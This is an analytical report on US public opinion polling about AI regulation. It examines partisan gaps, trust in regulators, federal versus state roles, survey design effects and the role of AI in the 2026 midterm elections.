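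Many people do want both. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% of voters said that states and the federal government should both regulate AI. Someone with that view would oppose barring states from acting and could still want Washington to lead. If the 70% who opposed a bar and Annenberg's 52% who wanted federal leadership described the same public, at least 22% would have to hold both views, since the two figures add up to 122%. (The polls were nine months apart and one covered voters rather than all adults, so this is only an illustration.)

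These answers fit a federal minimum that states can exceed better than a federal limit that they can't, but none of the polls tested that choice. The 2025 poll can't settle it because the moratorium included no federal law to replace state rules. Pollsters would need to describe a strict federal law and then ask whether states should be able to go beyond it.

Annenberg's figures also show little sign that Republican voters prefer state leadership. Republicans were 10 points less likely than Democrats to choose federal leadership, a gap with a margin of error of about 7 points, but they were no more likely to choose state leadership. More of them were unsure instead. Politico's poll of Trump voters also showed little sign of a preference for the states. Republican governors who defend state authority therefore seem to care about it more than their voters do.

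### Trust in regulators

Democrats want more regulation than Republicans do, but they have less trust in the government that would carry it out. In Pew's March 2025 survey, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop reported that more Democrats (54%) than Republicans (33%) trusted the European Union to do so. Most Republicans (81%) and Democrats (73%) distrusted China.

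The European result makes it unlikely that Democrats simply doubt that governments can regulate AI. The EU adopted a broad AI law in 2024 that imposes the kind of binding duties many Democrats want. Republicans may have distrusted the EU because of this law or because the EU is foreign, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares surveys from 2024, when Biden was president, and February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. The table shows the share of each party, including people who lean toward it, with little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

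| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively** | | |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| **U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |

In both years, the party that didn't hold the White House was more skeptical of federal regulators. A lasting Republican distrust of those regulators would not by itself explain this, because Republicans would then have been more skeptical both times. Averaged over the two surveys, skepticism was nearly the same in both parties, at 65.5% for Republicans and 64% for Democrats.

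A rough calculation separates the effect of the presidency from changes that affected everyone. Let *x* be the change in skepticism common to both parties between the surveys, and let *y* be the increase when a party loses the presidency, with an equal decrease when it wins. Democratic skepticism rose 20 points and Republican skepticism fell 9, so:

x + y = 20

x − y = −9

Solving these gives x = 5.5 and y = 14.5. On these assumptions, losing the presidency raised a party's skepticism by about 14 or 15 points, and other factors raised skepticism in both parties by 5 or 6 points.

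The assumptions may be wrong, because other things also affected the two parties differently. Democrats' skepticism of AI companies, which a president doesn't run, rose by 6 points while Republicans' fell by 7. The same calculation gives a *y* of 6.5 points for companies, nearly half the figure for government. Democrats may have come to see the industry as Trump's ally, in which case this change too is partly due to the presidency. But the parties' views of AI were already changing before Trump returned to office. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under Biden, and then to 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025.

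It's also hard to separate Trump's party from his policies. Because he prefers voluntary arrangements, a Democrat who wants binding rules has reason to doubt that his administration will regulate AI effectively. The same Democrat might have more confidence in a Republican president who supported Hawley's testing bill. The Pew surveys cover only one change of president, and the new president also changed AI policy.

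A better test will come in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president. If Democratic skepticism stays near 74%, Democrats are probably judging the president and his agencies. A clear fall would suggest that they also count Congress as part of "the U.S. government" when answering pollsters. The next change of party in the White House would be another test, especially if federal AI policy stayed much the same.

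So far, Democrats' distrust hasn't made them want less federal regulation. In surveys that both began on February 17, 2026, 74% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 77% told Annenberg that it had done too little to regulate AI. If both samples represented Democrats accurately, at least 51% held both views. Among Republicans the figures were 61% and 53%, so the overlap could be as small as 14%.

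Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to take the lead, although they were less confident that it would do the job well. This gap in support for federal leadership may reflect a lasting difference in views of federal power, since fewer Republicans wanted it even with their own party in charge. Annenberg has published no comparable figures from Biden's presidency, so it is too early to tell whether the gap also depends on who is president.

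## Why partisan gaps are narrow in some areas

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about protecting children and workers from AI but differ more on its environmental effects. Political scientists have explained similar patterns in other policy areas. Four of their explanations could apply to AI, and each predicts that something different would widen the gap between the parties.

| Explanation | Why a gap would be narrow | What would widen it |
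|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Nearly everyone wants the same result | Having to choose a way of achieving it |
| Support for specific rules | People who dislike regulation in general still like particular rules | Debating regulation in general |
| Weak elite cues | Party leaders send no clear signal, or conflicting ones | Leaders taking clear, opposing sides |
| No issue owner | Voters don't associate AI with either party | Tying AI to an issue that one party already owns |

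### Shared goals

The political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished position issues from valence issues in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963). On a position issue, voters disagree about what the government should do, such as whether to raise or cut taxes. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same result, such as honest officials, and the parties compete over which can deliver it.

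If AI safety is a valence issue, large majorities of both parties should support the goal and disagree mainly about who is competent to achieve it. Much of the survey evidence fits this pattern. In the September 2026 poll *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. The parties seem to differ much more on competence. Annenberg found a 65-point gap between them on whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump.

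A narrow partisan gap on a goal may widen once a bill specifies how to reach it. Members of Congress who all want to protect children disagree about whether platforms should have a duty of care. In the Fox News poll, Democrats and Republicans also split over coordinating with other countries, though presumably few people in either party want AI to be dangerous.

The valence explanation fits the environment less well, because almost nobody wants polluted rivers, yet Democrats give AI's environmental impact higher priority than Republicans do. Stokes argued that evidence, not logic, has to settle whether an issue is one of position or valence, and by that standard AI's environmental impact is at least partly a position issue. But this standard makes the explanation somewhat circular. The main evidence that child safety is a valence issue is that the parties agree on it, so calling it one doesn't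 explain why they agree.

### Support for specific rules

Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril analyzed surveys from 1964 in *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967). About half of Americans gave mostly conservative answers to questions about government in general, including whether it had gone too far in regulating business, but about two-thirds gave mostly liberal answers to questions about particular programs, such as federal aid to schools. Many people were in both groups.

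If this holds for AI, Republicans will be wary of regulation as an idea but support many individual rules, and the partisan gap should shrink as questions become more specific. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found this pattern in a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. On the general approach to AI, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation. Most other Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. But 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans would support privacy legislation, a gap of 9 points compared with 29 on the general question.

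Among the Republican legislators, 61% supported a privacy law and 62% didn't favor formal regulation overall, so at least 23% must have been in both groups. The sample was small, about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, and only about 2% of the legislators invited took part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Voters show a similar pattern in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, where most Republicans found the arguments against a government test convincing but favored the test anyway. A University of Massachusetts survey, described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, is less consistent with the theory. The pollsters expected a partisan divide over strict government regulation of AI because the parties differ on regulating business, but majorities in both parties supported it, as did 58% of respondents overall.

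Free and Cantril's explanation would predict a wide gap on such a broad question. The result can still fit their explanation if people think of "regulating AI" as a rule for one worrying product, more like food inspection than regulating business in general. If so, Republican leaders who attack "red tape" may be arguing against something their voters don't have in mind when they ask for AI rules.

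### Signals from party leaders

Most people don't have time to study policy, so they rely on leaders they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that when leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters in both parties move toward the shared position. When leaders divide, attentive voters follow their own side and the gap grows, while people who pay little attention change less. In 1964, for example, when most leaders backed the Vietnam War, politically aware liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970, leaders had split, and so had the most aware voters.

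Party leaders have sent confusing cues on AI. Hawley and DeSantis want protections that Trump opposes. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described Democrats as "all over the map" on what to do and noted that both parties' positions shifted often, which made it hard for voters to tell what either would do.

Many Republicans also haven't noticed Trump's position. *Trump and AI* found that only 42% of them thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. The poll took place on September 15 and 16, the same week Trump was attacking AI "doomers" online. Supporters who haven't noticed his position can hardly follow it, although some Republicans may have heard his argument and concluded that beating China is a kind of safety.

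Other Republicans recognized Trump's cue and disagreed with it. Since 73% prioritized safety themselves and 42% thought Trump prioritized innovation, at least 15% must have held both views. Data centers are a better test of whether Republicans follow his cues, because he has clearly urged towns to accept them. In September, UMass Poll found that Republicans opposed a center in their own community by 52% to 18%. The strongest supporters of his MAGA movement opposed one by a smaller margin, 42% to 25%, so Trump's encouragement may have weakened their opposition but hasn't reversed it.

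#### How Republican and Democratic concern converged

Pew's surveys on concern about AI show that a partisan gap can be narrow because the parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans were more worried than Democrats when the surveys began in 2021. The figures Anderson and Bishop reported imply that about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. By 2025, that Republican lead of about 13 points had become a Democratic lead of 1 point.

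The 1-point gap in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of lasting agreement, because concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. If both trends had continued at the same pace, Democrats would have been about 8 points more concerned than Republicans a year later. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern among all adults was 52% in June 2026, little changed from the year before, but opposite movements in the two parties can cancel out in a national figure.

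The timing gives Zaller's explanation some support. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures opinion daily, found that Republicans' average support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. It suggested people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party holds power. Party control can't be the whole explanation, because Democratic concern was already rising under Biden. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the warnings about AI that followed, are a more likely cause of at least part of that rise.

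#### Experiments with party labels

An experiment could separate the effect of party cues from everything else that changes over time. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to everyone, telling a random half that Democrats had proposed it and the other half that Republicans had. If cues matter, each party's supporters should like the rule more when told their own party proposed it. Geoffrey Cohen ran a similar experiment on welfare policy in *Party Over Policy* (2003). Students tended to back whichever plan he attributed to their own party, even when it conflicted with their usual views.

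*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) used party labels in an experiment on AI, but applied them to campaign conduct instead of policy proposals. Some respondents read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. Reading about the deception did little to lower either party's favorability. This suggests that party loyalty can withstand bad news about AI, but the experiment didn't measure how a party label would change support for a policy such as mandatory testing.

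In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democrats showed weaker support for a safety review linked to the White House. This is only a hint of such an effect, because the finding didn't come from an experiment.

### An issue that neither party owns

John Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996) that voters see each party as better at handling certain problems. Democrats have long had the advantage on social programs, for example, and Republicans on crime and defense. Candidates try to make elections about the issues their party owns. On other issues, such as the economy, the advantage can shift depending on how well the party in office performs.

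If neither party owns AI as an issue, neither should have a steady lead on it, and many voters should decline to choose one. Several 2026 polls can be used to test this. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 which party was better at dealing with AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fox News asked a similar question in April. So did two polls in September, a New York Times/Siena poll reported by Rothschild and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The table also includes autumn results from AP-NORC, reported by Labow, and from Navigator Research.

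| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The last column includes people who trusted neither party, trusted both equally, saw no difference, or had no opinion. It ranges from 3% to 61%, probably more because the polls offered different answer options than because opinion changed. In NBC's poll, 33% said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24% said the two were about the same. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, so many voters apparently have a weak preference that they give when a pollster pushes them.

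The polls also differ on which party leads. In September, Democrats led by 13 points in one poll and by 2 in another, while Republicans led by 2 in a third. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters that month, reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats. The leads in the NBC, Fox, New York Times/Siena and AP-NORC polls are all small enough to be due to chance. Democrats may have gained an edge by autumn, but voters don't associate AI with them as firmly as they do health care, on which Democrats had a 24-point lead in a Quinnipiac poll.

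The parties can be close on an issue because voters are evenly split over which one they trust, or because many don't choose either. Immigration is close because two large groups each trust their own side. In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led by 3 points on that issue, and only 9% of voters didn't choose a party. On AI, 29% didn't choose one, the most of the seven issues in the poll. Navigator also found that 44% trusted neither party or were unsure on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

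General disgust with politicians can't fully explain these results, because it would affect the other issues too. Even partisans are unsure about AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party would handle it better, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither party.

Petrocik's theory is mainly about how candidates win votes, so it doesn't by itself explain why the parties' policy views are close. Lawmakers may be able to cooperate on AI until a bill raises a familiar argument. Jacobson and colleagues examined this possibility in four cases of state legislation from 2019 to 2022.

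A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that software used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, began to stress transparency instead. The legislature dropped the bias requirement and unanimously passed a version that opened the tools to public inspection, even where companies claimed trade secrets.

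Illinois lawmakers from both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

The two Colorado cases are the most informative because they come from the same state a year apart. A 2021 law on insurers' use of AI, which supporters presented as protection against discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, some of the Republicans who had spoken against it voted for limits on facial recognition. Dislike of strict rules doesn't explain the difference, because the facial recognition law was stricter in some ways. It paused purchases by police and public schools. Racial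 discrimination was only one of several concerns in the 2022 debate, and six academics supported the bill.

Jacobson and colleagues concluded that AI bills become partisan when their backers tie them to a problem that already divides the parties. The Colorado laws also differed in whom they restricted. The first mainly affected private insurers, while the second limited police and other public bodies, a restriction that a Republican who distrusts government might welcome. All four measures became law, so they are weaker evidence about bills that party conflict stopped.

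Still, this explanation fits the wide gap on the environment, an issue long associated with Democrats. It also fits Republicans' strong support for keeping AI technology from foreign rivals, since national defense has traditionally been a Republican issue.

### Local officials and a seven-country experiment

Party strongly predicted support for AI regulation in one study of American officials, while political ideology had no clear effect in an experiment covering seven countries. The studies differ too much to contradict each other directly.

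*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and again a year later (504 respondents). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so repeating the questions showed how views had changed as AI became better known. The table shows the share who thought the government should regulate AI.

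| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| *Gap* | *32 points* | *16 points* |

The partisan gap halved in a year, and a 25-point rise in Republican support created a bipartisan majority. The survey can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but the rise shows that Republican officials' views weren't fixed by a general opposition to regulation.

The Democratic and Republican officials expected similar benefits and harms from AI, but the Democrats supported more policies to deal with them. Among all the officials, 80% favored stricter data privacy rules and 76% favored retraining, but only 52% favored auditing hiring software for bias. The weaker support for bias audits is consistent with the state cases.

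The seven-country study used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied in three ways:

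- whether the aim was innovation or safety;
- whether governments or technology companies were in charge;
- whether the rules were national or international.

People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. They did this separately for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about AI's benefits and risks in each area. The areas appeared in random order to even out any effect of answering about one first.

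Americans were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that prioritized safety than one that prioritized innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. This preference was similar in all three areas. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large and varied more by area. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and companies. Overall, they leaned toward government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

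Left-right ideology didn't affect people's choices between proposals or predict whether they agreed, in a separate question, that AI "requires regulation". People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety.

The studies' results may differ partly because their questions were different. The local officials were asked whether "the government" should regulate AI, which raises the question of how much power government should have. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't specify who would regulate AI, and every proposal in their experiment involved some kind of regulation. A conservative who wants companies to write and follow their own strict safety standards could agree that AI requires regulation and still oppose a government agency.

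The studies also compared different groups, since ideology isn't the same as party, and "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing in China as in Brazil. Averaging across countries could hide a divide in one of them. Americans made up about 14% of the respondents, so if ideology shifted preferences by 14 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the average effect would be only about 2 points. The experiment is good evidence that AI policy doesn't have to divide people along ideological lines, but it doesn't show that American partisans agree.

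Local politicians belong to parties and follow political arguments more closely than most people. Under Zaller's theory, party differences should therefore be larger among them than among the public, even if both groups answered the same question.

### Signs of a widening divide

In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans might be narrower if it also counted people who considered the risks somewhat serious.

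Most of the change in concern about AI ending humanity seems to have come from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. Since then, concern has risen to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. If Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI were the main cause of the divide, conservative concern should have fallen. Liberals may be reacting to Trump's embrace of the industry, or to new evidence about AI that conservatives have missed or found less convincing.

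Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies. The difference was 1 point in 2024. Republicans also rated Nvidia, Meta and X higher than Democrats did, by growing margins.

Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap suggests that Republicans may judge AI companies partly by their relations with Trump, because if they were only warming to AI in general, they should have favored Anthropic too. But 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the ranking, so there is no earlier figure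 to compare with opinions after the dispute. Its reputation for caution may also have appealed to Democrats regardless of the dispute.

These surveys measure fear and reputation, and the partisan gap in what people want government to do may grow at a different rate. YouGov found a 24-point gap on whether the risks are very serious, while *Trump and AI* found a 7-point gap that same month on prioritizing safety over innovation. A Republican who sees the risks as only somewhat serious may still think they justify a safety rule.

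## How firm the bipartisan agreement is

Surveys keep finding that majorities of both parties favor regulating AI. This may mean that voters have made up their minds and Congress lags behind them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Congress can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Alternatively, the agreement may be broad but weak. Pollsters rarely mention what rules would cost, who opposes them or which party's leaders support them, and support might shrink once voters hear these details about a real bill.

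Industry-backed campaign groups took the second reading further in October. They argued that people don't dislike AI enough for it to change their votes, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

### General questions about regulation

Three polls with broad questions about AI regulation showed very different partisan gaps. They are UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025), a Vanderbilt University poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, and Annenberg's spring survey.

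| Poll | Question | Dates and sample | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst | Should the government strictly regulate AI? | April 4–9, 2025; 1,000 respondents | 66% | 54% |
| Vanderbilt | Do you favor regulating AI? | February 20–23, 2026; 1,032 adults | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg | Has the government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adults | 77% (too little) | 53% (too little) |

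(The first two questions are paraphrased.) All six figures are majorities, but which party favors regulation more varies by poll. Support was higher among Democrats by 24 points in Annenberg's survey and 12 in the UMass poll, but higher among Republicans by 5 points in Vanderbilt's. The Republican lead is small enough to be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain the large difference between the Vanderbilt and Annenberg results, which came from interviews in the same weeks.

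Most of that difference came from Democrats, whose figure was 21 points higher in Annenberg's survey than in Vanderbilt's, while the Republican figure was 8 points lower. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, which gave Democrats who disliked Trump another reason to say "too little". People asked only whether to regulate AI don't have to judge the government, and a Democrat might even hesitate to give Trump's officials more power.

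The subject may also have differed. Axios described the Vanderbilt result as support for regulating AI, but Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* described the same percentages as support for "technology regulation". A Republican who resents social media companies could favor technology regulation without thinking of AI.

In the Annenberg survey, 39% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount and 7% said it had done too much, compared with 14% and 9% of Democrats. Republicans who don't want more regulation are thus mostly content with the current amount. Trump could keep his policy without upsetting them, but few voters in either party want less regulation.

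Some press accounts of the Annenberg survey understated the partisan gap. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure" and that the partisan gap "shrinks to almost nothing". The same article later gave the figures as 77% and 53%. The gap looked small because the article compared it with answers to Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump, which split the parties widely even when the subject was AI.

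The political scientists who ran the UMass poll also overstated the agreement. They wrote in the Cobb County Courier that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation, despite a 12-point gap. If about 400 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points, so the gap was probably real. Party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, age, income and other traits. But ideology is much of what separates Democrats from Republicans, so controlling for it can obscure differences between the parties' voters that a senator still has to deal with.

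### Agreement bias and easy answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It could have inflated the UMass result, because the pollsters counted people who agreed that the government should regulate AI strictly.

A pollster can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 50% of people want strict regulation, 35% don't, and 15% agree with any statement. Then 65% of one half will agree that the government should regulate AI strictly, and 50% of the other half will agree that it shouldn't. These add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points are the people who agree with any statement.

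Another way to avoid agreement bias is to offer a balanced set of answers instead of a statement. In March, for YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), 1,116 adult citizens each said whether the government should regulate a random 25 of 45 industries more, less or the same amount. For AI, 59% said "much more" and 20% said "somewhat more", while 5% wanted less regulation. The next highest shares for "much more" were 44% for cryptocurrency and 43% for health insurance, and tobacco had 35%. Neither agreement bias nor a general preference for more regulation can produce that result. A majority also supported regulating AI in the Maryland survey, even though respondents read arguments against a government test before they answered.

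The majority therefore holds up in surveys with balanced designs, but vague answer options make it look bigger. Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents wanted either "significant" or "some" government regulation of AI, with demand crossing party lines. Nearly anyone could choose "some", including both Sanders and a supporter of Trump's policy who wants fraud law to cover AI.

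Leaving out "not sure" has a similar effect. In June, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about making AI companies publish their safety-test results, with four choices from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and no neutral option. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% were in favor. Just as many supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. That month, the AI Policy Institute, which let people say they were unsure and mostly gave arguments for each side, found 72% support in each party for mandatory safety tests. The proposals weren't identical, but the 17-point difference gives some idea of how much the format affects support.

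### When regulation has a cost

Four polls asked people to choose between AI safety or regulation and something they might have to give up for it. The two earliest, both from 2025, are Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The table shows the share of respondents who chose safety, overall and by party.

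| Poll | What safety might cost | Chose safety | Chose the alternative | Neither or unsure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 11% | 88% | 79% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Less priority for innovation | 80% | 19% | 1% | 83% | 77% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | 18% | Majority | Majority |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might take the lead | 43% | 33% | 23% | 42% | 48% |

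The lead for safety falls from 71 points in the first row to 10 in the last, where there is no longer a bipartisan majority. The partisan gap hardly grows, and it never exceeds 9 points where exact figures exist. A more serious downside seems to weaken support in both parties rather than divide them.

Gallup's wording favored the pro-safety side. It asked whether the government should *maintain* rules for AI safety and data security even if development was slower, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Someone satisfied with the law in 2025 could choose the first option without wanting anything new. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so the 79% figure for Republicans is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. Change Research asked about "strict rules" and found less support.

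Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public interest, which few people oppose, and promoting innovation. Answers differed much more by age than by party. Among voters under 30, 66% put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and older. Nearly 8 in 10 voters also called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but that could include people who want Congress to override state laws.

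Slower development is also little sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast, as most Democrats and about half of Republicans did in September. Fifty-seven percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help medical research, so a pollster could pose a harder tradeoff by asking whether they would accept a mandatory safety review if it delayed new treatments by a year.

Opponents of regulation most often warn that it could lose the US its lead over China. In the Change Research survey, 65% of voters considered protecting that lead a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. Since 62% wanted strict rules, at least 27% must have wanted both. The Napolitan question required a choice between the two, and many respondents couldn't make one. The public also split on Politico's question about losing the lead.

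A senator weighing a contested bill should probably give the Napolitan result more weight than Gallup's, because opponents will certainly bring up China. But the Napolitan question presented strict regulation as risking a Chinese lead, and supporters of a 30-day safety test would dispute that in the same debate.

### Sponsors and party leaders

An advocacy group that pays for a poll chooses the questions, and it can mislead with accurate numbers by publishing only the results it likes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Voters would probably reject billionaires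 on almost any subject, so this result is weak evidence of bipartisan agreement on AI regulation.

The same poll found that AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about. That result is more credible than the first because it doesn't help the sponsor. Fox News and Annenberg, which had no comparable campaign to promote, also found majorities for regulation in each party. The agreement is therefore probably real but weaker than sponsors have claimed.

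Few polls have told people which politician is behind a proposal. In June, Verasight (2026) asked about a plan for transferring stock in AI companies, and 48% of Republicans supported it even when the question tied it to Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. Measuring how much his name reduced support would require a comparison with Republicans who read the same proposal without it. The effect might also be larger or smaller for safety rules, which are quite different from stock transfers.

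### How much AI matters to voters

Politicians can safely ignore a popular demand if voters care more about other things. Late in 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About 7 in 10 mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. AI wasn't among the issues AP-NORC singled out.

AI had risen slightly among voters' priorities by October. Hashim and colleagues cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue most important to their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In battleground states the figure was below 1%, but AI ranked above crime and gun policy there. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% of respondents called AI the country's most important problem.

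An exit poll then seemed to show the opposite. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that NBC found 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A few days later, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI was "the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

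Both figures can be right, because a voter can name only one top issue but any number of major factors. Someone angry about electricity bills might give the cost of living as their top issue and still tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument about NBC's pre-election poll, in which 3% chose data centers as the top issue and a plurality chose the cost of living.

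Neither question shows how many people would have voted differently if AI hadn't been an issue. Probably few Republicans would have. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

A small group can still matter if it votes on one issue. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of campaign groups that favor AI safety rules, has compared politics to "stitching together intense voters". If 3% of voters chose a candidate on AI alone and two-thirds of them favored the same side, that side would gain 2 points and its opponent 1, for a net gain of one point. That would decide a very close race but not most others.

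### AI in the 2026 midterms

The firmest evidence of agreement comes from local ballots rather than polls, because people who voted against data centers gave up possible jobs and tax revenue. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests on data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in Newsweek's webinar that Democratic and Republican areas didn't differ much in how they voted.

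However, towns with strong feelings about data centers were more likely to hold votes on them. These local votes are also weak evidence of how residents view mandatory model testing. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating some of the opposition to data centers as a national mandate, because parts of the country want the development.

Candidates thought AI could win votes. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. It is less clear whether the messages worked. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested this was because Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't use the issue to set themselves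 apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new subject.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, concluded that many factors drove the results but that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. These conclusions are compatible because WilmerHale was describing what candidates talked about, while Hashim was describing what decided votes. Both expected much more action on AI in the new Congress.

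### From public support to federal law

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because opponents can block a vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic and 44 Republican seats in the Senate, with one undecided, and 256 Democratic and 169 Republican seats in the House, with ten undecided. If every Democratic senator supported an AI bill, it would need only four or five Republicans, depending on the undecided seat.

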